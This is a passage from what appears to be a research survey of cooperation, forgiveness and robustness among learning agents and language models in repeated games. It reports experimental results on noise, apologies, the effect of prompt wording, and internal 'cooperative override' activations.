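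Experiments with small networks support this explanation. Lee and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament, with the standard payoffs, that included M-FOS and SHAPER, the two methods ShapeLLM builds on. M-FOS earned 3.88 points a round against a naive learner, which earned 1.08. When M-FOS played SHAPER, they earned 1.42 and 1.35 respectively, not much better than mutual defection. When M-FOS agents increasingly trained with each other, they reached 2.99 points each, almost full cooperation.

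Their own method, DUOS, trains against a mix of copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies to learn the rule an agent uses to update itself. It exploited a naive learner, earning 3.96 points a round to the learner's 0.90, while two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. DUOS had to keep adapting to get the naive learner to cooperate. The naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end of their matches, but it cooperated in only 14.1% when the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed from the start at its final policy. Companies usually deploy language models with fixed weights, so an agent could shape a partner in this way only by adapting to the history in its prompt.

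In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) developed an update that accounts for the partner's learning without needing the second derivatives that LOLA uses. Weis and colleagues drew on that work for their account of how mutual extortion turns into cooperation.

With another 2026 method, an agent does not need to see its partner's payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates what an outcome is worth to its partner by applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed. It learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one, and switches between them according to how the partner behaves. A single such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method assumes that both players have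 the same options and similar incentives, which is reasonable in the prisoner's dilemma but less so between a buyer and a seller. Morri and colleagues have not tried it on language models.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies a version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents to simulated investment decisions, again without language models. The formula adds a term for each partner, but every term has the same weight, based on the agent's own recent gains and losses. If one partner exploits the agent, the weight becomes negative for all partners, and training favours moves that also hurt those who had cooperated.

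## Mistakes, noise and the recovery of cooperation

An agent that answers defection with defection will usually do the same when the defection was accidental. If its partner also retaliates, one slip can start a cycle of retaliation that lowers both players' payoffs far more than the slip itself did. Most of the matches described so far provide little evidence about how such cycles end, because the games executed every move exactly as the player chose it.

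Three kinds of error can disrupt cooperation. An agent may try to cooperate but defect by accident, as when a payment fails to go through, and both players then see the same defection. An agent may also misread its partner's cooperation as a defection, for example by overlooking a delivery, and then only that agent registers a defection. A language model may also depart from the rule it usually follows, because its answers are sampled at random or because it loses track of a long prompt. Nothing outside the model has failed, so neither player can attribute the departure to an external accident.

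### One slip between identical agents

Suppose two copies of the same strategy have been cooperating, and one of them defects by accident in round one. The table shows both agents' moves, with those of the agent that made the error listed first. The last column gives each agent's average payoff per round over a very long match with rare but recurring errors.

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long-run average |
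|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 3.00 |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.75 |

After one slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0. A second slip is then equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to cause mutual defection, which lasts until a third slip. Over time the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, so each player's average payoff per round is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25.

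Forgiver behaves the same way at first, but a second mistake ends the alternating defections, leading either to mutual cooperation or to one round of mutual defection followed by cooperation. The pair therefore spends about half its time cooperating, for 3 points each per round, and half alternating defections, for an average of 2.5. Win-stay, lose-shift does best because the player that gained 5 points by defecting does so again while the other player switches to defection. Both then score 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

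This ranking changes when players take turns. If one Forgiver defects by mistake, the other punishes once, the first retaliates once, and both then cooperate. Zagorsky and colleagues calculated scores for 100 rounds of the turn-taking game with a 5% error rate, where perfect cooperation would earn 200 points. Two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, compared with 106.5 for two win-stay, lose-shift players and 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players. Agents that negotiate by exchanging offers also take turns, so results from simultaneous games may not carry over to them.

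A misread move has the same effect as a flipped one, but a round later. The agent that wrongly believes its partner defected retaliates, and its partner sees an unprovoked defection. After a flipped move, an agent that knows its own move went wrong can accept one retaliation without answering it, a rule game theorists call contrite tit-for-tat. This ends the cycle of retaliation between tit-for-tat players in two rounds. The rule doesn't help after a misreading, because the agent at fault thinks its partner was at fault.

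### How the inferred strategies recover

The same reasoning applies to the five strategies that Pal and colleagues inferred from separate questions. The next table gives the average number of rounds from a slip until both copies cooperate again, and the total points the pair loses compared with unbroken cooperation. The first two rows are for comparison.

| Pair | Rounds to recover | Points lost by the pair |
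|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Only after another error | 1 per round |
| GPT-4o | Never | 1, then 4 per round |

When one of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro defects by mistake, both nearly always defect in the next round. After mutual defection, each cooperates with probability 0.42, so both cooperate only 18% of the time. In another 49% of cases only one cooperates, and the pair usually falls back into mutual defection. Let u be the expected number of rounds until both cooperate again after a one-sided defection, and d the same number after mutual defection. Then u = 1 + 0.98d + 0.02u and d = 1 + 0.4872u + 0.3364d, so u is about 9.5 rounds, nearly as long as a whole match in many of the experiments.

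Llama 3.3 takes longer to recover than GPT-5 but loses fewer points, because its copies mostly take turns defecting. The pair loses 1 point a round that way, compared with 4 when both defect. Claude Sonnet 4's result is based on 50 answers in which it never forgave a partner that had just exploited it. If its true forgiveness rate then were 7%, about the highest rate consistent with those answers, the retaliation would end after 14 rounds on average.

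Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won most of Pal and colleagues' tournaments, but those calculations included no accidental moves. When Forgiver plays a copy of itself, the two can recover cooperation after a round in which both defected, but not after one in which only one of them did.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Forgiveness ends these cycles of retaliation, but a partner can exploit it. At the standard payoffs, generous tit-for-tat is safe from exploitation as long as q is no more than 1/3. A partner that defects gains 2 points and expects to lose 3(1 − q) to retaliation, and within that limit the loss is at least as large as the gain. When q is 1/3, two copies of the strategy recover from a slip in three rounds on average.

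The limit assumes that the next round is certain to happen. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the partner expects to lose only 2.7(1 − q), and the limit falls to 0.26.

Noise also lowers the limit on forgiveness, although forgiveness is most useful in noisy games. If 10% of all moves flip, the agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after a cooperation and 0.1 + 0.8q after a defection. The gap between these probabilities discourages defection, and noise shrinks it from 1 − q to 0.8(1 − q). Flipped moves also affect the payoffs, and with both effects included the limit is about 0.23. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 26% of its answers after its partner had exploited it, which is within the limit without noise but slightly above the limit with it.

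### Strategies that models write in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested models' strategies under noise. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in plain language, which GPT-4o turned into Python programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, one asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and one presented the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip.

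The table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies met.

| Model and prompt | No errors | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this error rate, two agents that always try to cooperate would average 2.89. Two generous tit-for-tat players with q at 1/3 would average 2.74, two Forgivers 2.65, two win-stay, lose-shift players 2.60 and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. GPT-4o's strategies therefore did about as well as the better simple rules. With two of the three prompts, Claude's strategies did worse than tit-for-tat, although they had cooperated almost perfectly when there were no errors.

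Mutual defection occurred in at most 43% of the rounds between Claude's strategies, somewhat less than the share of about half that Willis and colleagues infer. This limit follows from the average payoff of 2.05 and the rate at which moves flip, which makes one player cooperate while the other defects in at least 18% of rounds, whatever the players intend.

One possible cause is that Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compared their own running total with the opponent's. If a strategy retaliates whenever it is behind, an accidental defection by its opponent will trigger retaliation, which may put the opponent behind and lead it to retaliate too. Claude's strategies did much better when the prompt presented the game as a story. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model understands accidental defections more easily in a realistic setting.

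Noise also reduced the penalty for aggression. Against the cooperative strategies that Claude wrote with self-criticism, an aggressive strategy averaged 2.18 without errors, while a cooperative one averaged 2.86. With errors, the averages were 2.02 and 2.05, so the aggressive strategy still did worse, but only slightly.

### Populations under noise

To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 agents. Every agent plays every other, using a strategy drawn at random from those written for its attitude. The program then picks one agent, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and replaces a randomly selected agent with a copy of it. This repeats until all 12 share one attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same simulation with four newer models, 500 times per condition instead of 100.

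The table shows the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, first without noise and then with it. Each population began with four agents of each attitude, so if attitude did not affect scores, the share would be 33%.

| Model | Direct | Self-criticism | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% → 16% | 19% → 28% | 13% → 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 15% | 16% → 37% | 14% → 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 23% → 29% | 5% → 28% |
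| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 21% → 36% | 24% → 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 27% → 32% | 19% → 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 4% → 25% | 12% → 31% |

Noise raised the share in every case, though some of the differences for the two older models are within sampling error. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a defection might be an accident. A simpler explanation, which fits most of the numbers, is that noise brings the attitudes' scores closer together, so chance plays a larger part in which one takes over and the results move towards 33%. When Zúñiga Bolívar started the new models' populations with eight aggressive agents out of 12, noise moved the results towards the starting share of 67%, to between 52% and 77%.

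Zúñiga Bolívar also asked whether newer models cope better with noise. The results are not good evidence that Claude has become more tolerant of errors. With noise, the share of runs that ended all-cooperative fell by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference is not statistically significant. The share of aggressive runs rose more for the newer model, by an average of 17 points compared with 12. This second measure seems better, because neutral strategies mostly play like cooperative ones, so a shift between the two matters little. The comparison is imperfect because each developer's own model wrote the programs in the newer study.

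Besides increasing the role of chance, noise can favour defectors when no available strategy handles it well. Han and colleagues calculated how a population would evolve if its members could only always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or play win-stay, lose-shift. At their baseline payoffs, the long-run share of always defect was 28% without errors, 61% with a 5% error rate and 80% with a 10% rate. A constant defector can exploit tit-for-tat only in the opening round if neither player makes errors. Errors give the defector further gains, because tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates by mistake or in response to the defector's accidental cooperation. Han and colleagues left out generous tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so their result doesn't show that noise favours defectors in general.

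### When the model itself departs from a rule

A program follows its rule exactly, so the experiments with written strategies leave out the third kind of error. Han and colleagues' matches give a rough idea of how common it is. For each ten-round record, they counted the rounds that broke the closest of the same four rules and divided by ten to get an implied error rate. This rate averaged 7.3% for Grok 4.20, 7.4% for Qwen3 235B, 10.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 20.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

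By a rough calculation, an agent that tossed a coin every round would score about 33% rather than 50%, because one of the four rules would usually fit its moves fairly well by luck. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano were therefore closer to random play than they appear from a rate of about 21%.

The rates reflect more than unreliability, and Han and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. A model that perfectly followed Forgiver or grim trigger would sometimes appear to make errors, because neither rule is among the four. The prompt also announced the number of rounds, so a model that deliberately defected in the last one would appear to make an error. Low rates can be misleading too. In about 60% of their games, Grok and Qwen either always cooperated or always defected, which fits a rule exactly but involves no reciprocity.

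Errors also make it harder to identify the rule an agent is following. Han and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the four rules in artificial matches. It was right 98.5% of the time when error rates were up to 5%, 93.6% at 10% and 81.1% at 20%. A developer who tests an agent in short matches may therefore be unable to tell whether an unexpected defection was a slip or part of the agent's strategy.

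### Returning to cooperation after one defection

A prompt can change how a model responds to a defection. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round three against the script that defects only in round one. They based the test on experiments in which people forgave more readily when they knew that others could make mistakes.

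GPT-4's new behaviour was still no more forgiving than tit-for-tat, which would also defect in round two and resume cooperation in round three. It worked well because the script kept cooperating after GPT-4 retaliated. Two agents that both responded this way would take turns defecting. For two copies of the model to recover from an accidental defection, the prompt would have to make them sometimes cooperate immediately after the other defects, and this test doesn't show that it did.

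Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, forced a defection midway through a match between two Gemini agents. The agents played a Cournot game, in which each chooses how much to produce and higher total output lowers everyone's profit. They had settled on 3.75 units each, the amount that maximises their combined profit. The researchers then raised one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to a partner producing 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. When the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

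Cooperation returned after an unusually generous move by the agent that had defected. It produced 2.5 while its partner produced 3.75, so it earned 21.9 points, about 6 fewer than under mutual cooperation, and its partner earned 32.8, about 5 more. The test doesn't show whether the partner would have forgiven the agent for just returning to 3.75, or what the agent would have done if the program had not chosen its moves. The researchers also illustrate only one run.

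### Apologies and compensation

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use the chance to tell another player that they defected by mistake. Their November 2026 report covers Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each paired with a copy of itself. The prompt stated the outcome of the previous round, and each agent decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words. Both agents then saw each other's messages and stated reasons before choosing their next move.

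The table covers cases in which one agent had defected on a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always cooperated after apologising, as contrite tit-for-tat would. Their victims also cooperated far more often than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had in Pal and colleagues' questions, where neither ever cooperated after being exploited. The apologies may explain the difference, but the models and payoffs had also changed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time, so there are few cases without an apology for comparison. Claude sometimes didn't apologise, and in those cases its victims cooperated 46% of the time.

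Mistral's apologies were a poor predictor of its behaviour. It also apologised whenever its partner had exploited it. When the prompt described only the latest round, both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 of these cases.

Whether this much forgiveness is safe depends on the payoffs, which Ufeoshi and colleagues varied. According to the formula for generous tit-for-tat, an agent could safely forgive two-thirds of defections in their conventional game and three-quarters in the mild one, but none in the harsh one. In the harsh game, a player that defects once breaks even when its opponent is certain to retaliate once. Since the published rates combine the three games, they can't show whether the models were more cautious where forgiveness was riskier. An agent that forgives in response to words alone also invites false apologies.

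Compensation could reduce the risk that a forgiving agent is exploited. At the standard payoffs, a partner gains 2 points from a single defection, so it does not profit if it gives its victim more than 2 in compensation. The victim could then forgive every such defection without being exploited.

In a second experiment, agents that apologised could take on some of their partner's penalty points. After exploiting a cooperator, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 trials, and both copies cooperated in the next round in all 29. Gemini 3.1 Pro took on points in only 8 trials, but mutual cooperation followed in all 8. Mistral took on points in all 30, but mutual cooperation followed in only one. Claude's copies both cooperated in 3 of the 14 trials where Claude took on points and in 9 of the 16 where it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few trials.

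For all four models, the average payment was between 3.5 and 5 points, more than the 2 points that a defection gained in the conventional and mild games. However, the payments changed only the scores shown to the agents, and the experiment ended after the next move. The prompts also described the defection as the agent's choice, so the experiments test how models make up after a deliberate defection. An agent might respond differently if it knew the defection was an accident.

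### What to expect from game-trained agents

The main studies that trained language models on repeated games, by Tennant, Piche and Garcia Segura and their colleagues, used games without noise, in which every move was carried out as chosen. We can therefore only infer some of how their agents would handle noise, based on the rules the agents learned and the rewards behind those rules.

Agents that Tennant and colleagues trained on a combination of payoffs and a moral penalty learned something close to strict tit-for-tat. With the study's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, even rare errors should lower the average score of two such agents from 3 points a round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, to 2. Adding noise to the training probably wouldn't help, because the reward favours retaliation after any defection, accidental or not. Agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs should return to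 mutual cooperation immediately after an error, since they cooperate after almost any move.

The response of Advantage Alignment agents to mistakes is harder to predict. Piche and colleagues' agents averaged 2.96 points a round against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, so over a ten-round match a pair scored about 0.8 points less than it would have with full cooperation. A few mistakes that each set off long retaliation could produce that average, as could more frequent mistakes after which the agents quickly returned to cooperating.

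The training rule may become less tolerant of accidental defections as training succeeds. It favours hurting the partner when the discounted sum of the agent's recent advantages is negative. With the advantages from the earlier worked example, where the agents still played at random, one defection after four or more rounds of cooperation would leave the sum slightly positive, so training would still favour helping the partner. Once the agents expect cooperation, however, another cooperative round adds roughly zero, and a single defection makes the sum clearly negative.

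Trained agents encounter some slips, because policy-gradient training samples each move from the model's probabilities. But as an agent becomes more certain to cooperate, slips become rare and it has fewer chances to learn how to respond to them. Deliberately flipping some moves during training would keep supplying examples. If later rounds counted enough, an agent trained against tit-for-tat would learn to forgive, because cooperating after an accident stops the exchange of retaliation. It would also need to train against partners that exploit forgiveness, or it could learn to forgive every defection.

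Weis and colleagues trained small networks in roughly this way. The randomly drawn strategies their agents trained against often defect without provocation, so the agents had to judge a partner from a run of moves rather than from any single one. This should make them more tolerant of an isolated mistake. One could test this prediction without further training by flipping a fixed share of moves in matches between the finished agents and counting the rounds until both cooperate again.

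## Whether behaviour survives changes of wording, payoffs and horizon

An agent that recovers from mistakes under one prompt may behave differently under another. A consistent agent behaves the same when only the wording changes, but adjusts when the payoffs or horizon change. Prompted and game-trained agents have both failed to meet parts of this standard, in different ways.

### One added sentence

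Pal and colleagues added nine sentences to their questions, one at a time, and inferred each model's strategy again. The table gives the closest strategy for six of the sentences and for the original prompt.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
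| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit-for-tat |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay, lose-shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grim trigger |
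| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Most of these shifts are reasonable responses to an instruction. A model told to exploit its partner should defect, and an agent that always defects never scores less than its partner. But "Play like a pro" doesn't specify a strategy, and it still made Llama 3.3 stop forgiving and made Claude Sonnet 4 keep exploiting a cooperator once it had started. A company that adds a line about winning to its purchasing agent's instructions could unintentionally stop the agent from reciprocating.

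### Shorter matches and costlier cooperation

The original prompt described the interaction only as lasting several rounds. Pal and colleagues replaced this with a stated 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance that the match would end after each round. A higher chance should make agents less tolerant of defection.

At all four settings, Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver and Llama 3.3 played grim trigger. Llama didn't need to change its rule, since at the standard payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation as long as another round is at least 50% likely. But Claude needed a different rule when each round had a 50% chance of being the last, because a constant defector then averages 3.67 points a round against Forgiver, compared with 3 for cooperating.

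As the chance of stopping rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but neither model produced an equilibrium strategy at any of the four settings.

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o seem to have reacted more to the added sentence about the chance of the game ending than to the probability it gave. Llama had forgiven some defections when the prompt said "several rounds", but it stopped forgiving them even when the stated chance of ending was only 1%. GPT-4o became more forgiving, moving from grim trigger to a strategy between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift.

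The game in which cooperating gave up more points, and a constant defector could exploit Claude Sonnet 4, was one of a series. In these games R is 10, S is 0, T is 10 + x and P is x, so cooperating always earns x fewer points than defecting. Once x exceeds 5, constant defection against Forgiver earns more than cooperation, but Claude kept playing Forgiver up to x = 9 and switched to tit-for-tat only at x = 10, where mutual cooperation no longer earns more than mutual defection.

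GPT-5 did better on this test, moving from the Forgiver strategy to nearly always defecting as the cost rose. Gemini and GPT-4o switched from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger, with Gemini also defecting in the opening round. Llama's willingness to cooperate after mutual defection fell overall but rose at some points. None of the five models responded sensibly to every change.

### The size of the numbers

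Han and colleagues tested whether models ignore the scale of the payoffs, as a consistent agent should. They multiplied baseline penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each agent, in one line, that it was either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns show the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" agents minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

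| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models' cooperation changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. Its cooperation rate varied by 64 percentage points, but the five-model average varied by only 15 because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

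An agent that cared about something other than the stated penalties could reasonably respond to their scale. For example, an agent with a fixed reluctance to betray its partner should cooperate less as the stakes grow, because that reluctance becomes smaller relative to the penalties. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano instead cooperated more as the stakes grew. Most of the large changes occurred among the smallest numbers, so the models may have been reacting to decimals as much as to low stakes, and the experiment can't separate the two.

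Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every payoff scale when given a selfish persona, and all five models did so when no penalty exceeded 1. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, in which "cooperative" could mean helping the interrogators. That might explain part of the reversal, but not why the effect changes direction in Claude and Gemini depending on the size of the penalties.

Han and colleagues ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each model's sensitivity to scale varied about twofold between languages, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. These differences may not come from language itself, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximise their reward. A model that followed this goal literally could have aimed for the largest penalty. Comparisons between scales within one language avoid this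 problem.

### The words Cooperate and Defect

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested how much cooperation depends on the names of the options. Copies of four open chat models played each other for 50 rounds at the standard payoffs. The initial prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, called the options Cooperate and Defect, and stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium. The researchers then removed these cues step by step. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when the models answered with a single word.

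| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement about equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Also without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also with the options renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated at least 89% of the time when the options were called Cooperate and Defect. When the options were called Circle and Square instead, their cooperation fell by roughly half or more. In six newly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

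Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the larger models' cooperation as a failure to play the equilibrium. That description is accurate only for a one-round game, because conditional cooperation can also be an equilibrium in a long match with no announced end.

The larger models retaliated against Llama 3 8B, which almost always defects under the original prompt, and both sides ended up defecting. The published distances from equilibrium imply that the larger model cooperated in only about two or three of the 50 rounds. The wording raised cooperation between cooperative partners but did not make the larger models cooperate unconditionally.

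### What happens inside the model

The researchers used the logit lens to find where in the model the preference for cooperation arises. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, each of which adds to a running set of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion after earlier layers to show which token would be most probable if processing stopped there.

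The test prompts listed 5 to 24 earlier rounds in which both players had always defected. In Llama 3 8B, readings from the first 24 of 32 layers pointed to Defect. The probability of Cooperate then rose sharply to 95% near the end, but fell to 39% at the last layer. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B showed a similar late rise, both reaching 97%, but ended at 82% and 59% respectively. The researchers call this late rise a cooperative override.

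With Circle and Square as labels, the late surge disappeared in the 8B model, which supports the view that the words trigger it. But when the researchers removed both the statement about equilibrium and the name of the game, the model's cooperation rose from 2% to about 50% while its internal readings hardly changed, so the surge alone doesn't determine what the model does.

The final readings do not match how the models play when they reason step by step, although the paper claims they do. Llama 3 70B had the highest final reading for Cooperate but nearly always defected when it reasoned step by step. The paper describes this model's distance of zero from the equilibrium as full cooperation, but zero means mutual defection. The final readings fit the one-word answers better, since only the 8B model's reading falls below half.

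The override was stronger in the base version of Llama 3 8B, where the reading for Cooperate peaked near 99% and stayed high to the end. Later training therefore seems to have weakened the tendency, which agrees with the *CoopShift* finding that average cooperation fell after training on demonstrations. The result also has the same possible flaw, because Cooperate was always listed first and a base model that favoured the first option would produce a similar reading.

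### Steering along one direction

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the 8B model's choice by shifting its internal activations. They computed a direction in the residual stream from the difference between the model's average activations on contrasting prompts. Shifting the activations one way along this direction made Defect 99.5% likely, and shifting them the other way made Cooperate up to 97% likely, though large shifts made the model's text incoherent.

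In a more precise intervention, the researchers set the strength of this one component at a single layer and a single position in the prompt. As they raised the strength in 20 steps, the probability of Cooperate rose at every step, from 0% to 93%, and the text stayed fluent.

Calling this the model's cooperation direction would overstate the evidence. When the researchers repeated the calculation on three new sets of prompts, they got directions that were nearly identical to one another but almost unrelated to the original, and that gave little control over the choice in the more precise test. In the stag hunt, pushing the model along the original direction towards "cooperation" made it choose hare, the less cooperative option.

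For experiments that use the words Cooperate and Defect, the behavioural results matter more than the internal ones. A high cooperation rate in these experiments may partly reflect the vocabulary. Comparisons between partners are safer, because the words stay the same while the partner's behaviour changes. Many of the main studies of prompted agents avoided the problem by using neutral labels, and the five models that Pal and colleagues tested always continued mutual cooperation when the options were labelled L and R. Newer models may depend less on the words, though the prompts also differed.

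### A new partner every round

Reciprocity with one partner may not carry over to a group in which partners keep changing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations with six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt showed up to three past rounds and gave an 80% chance of another round. When partners changed, each agent saw its new partner's record, so it could reward or punish that partner for how it had treated others.

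The payoffs T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 2, so the group's average payoff equals 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The cooperation rates below are calculated from average payoffs using this rule.

| Prisoner's dilemma setting | Average payoff | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1.10 | 10% |
| Same partner throughout | 1.77 | 77% |
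| New partner each round, with its record | 1.41 | 41% |
| The same, with the records of its past partners too | 1.36 | 36% |

Changing the partners roughly halved cooperation, probably because an agent then had to judge a conflict between two others. A partner whose record shows a defection may have exploited someone or punished an exploiter. The fuller records could help an agent tell which, but they did not raise cooperation.

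Tewolde and colleagues found that, across the four games they studied, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Lengthening the horizon also had the opposite of the expected effect. Cooperation with changing partners fell from 54% to 41% and then 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Cooperation with a fixed partner showed no clear trend. Each combination ran only three times, but the lack of response to the horizon fits Pal and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3.

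Gao and Raffo found slightly more cooperation on average when agents changed partners than when they kept the same one. Their agents saw no record of a new partner's past behaviour.

### Moving a trained rule to other games

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the agents they had trained on the prisoner's dilemma would follow the same rule in four other games against a random partner. They also renamed the options, from action1 and action2 to action3 and action4. The table gives the payoffs, with the agent's first. They count the first option as cooperation in every game.

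| Game | Both choose first option | Agent first, partner second | Agent second, partner first | Both choose second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The agent trained only on the penalty for defecting against a cooperator almost never chose the second option after its partner had chosen the first, in any of the four games. The agent trained on the sum of both players' payoffs chose the first option nearly every time, whatever the game.

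Staying with the first option is a clear failure in defective coordination, where the two players earn a total of 8 if both choose the second option and 2 if both choose the first. An agent that had learned to maximise the total would switch to the second option. This agent had apparently learned to pick the option that stood for cooperation in training.

The penalty-trained agent's success is also less impressive in this game, because players earn at most 1 point each when both choose the first option. "Defecting" on a cooperator is therefore the friendlier move if the partner also defects. A person who followed the norm because they cared about fair treatment would notice that the options had changed their meaning.

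### A norm or a response to labels

The agents followed the rule when given new labels but not when the researchers swapped the old ones. After the swap, action2 meant cooperation and action1 meant defection, and the selfish agent appeared highly moral while the morally trained agents did worse. The agents still chose the labels that training had rewarded, even though the payoff table now gave those labels the opposite meaning.

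An agent could also have used a similar shortcut in the test with new labels. The lower number stood for cooperation in both pairs of labels, so the agent could have treated action3 as the new action1 without reading the payoffs. Labelling the cooperative option action4 would have made the test harder.

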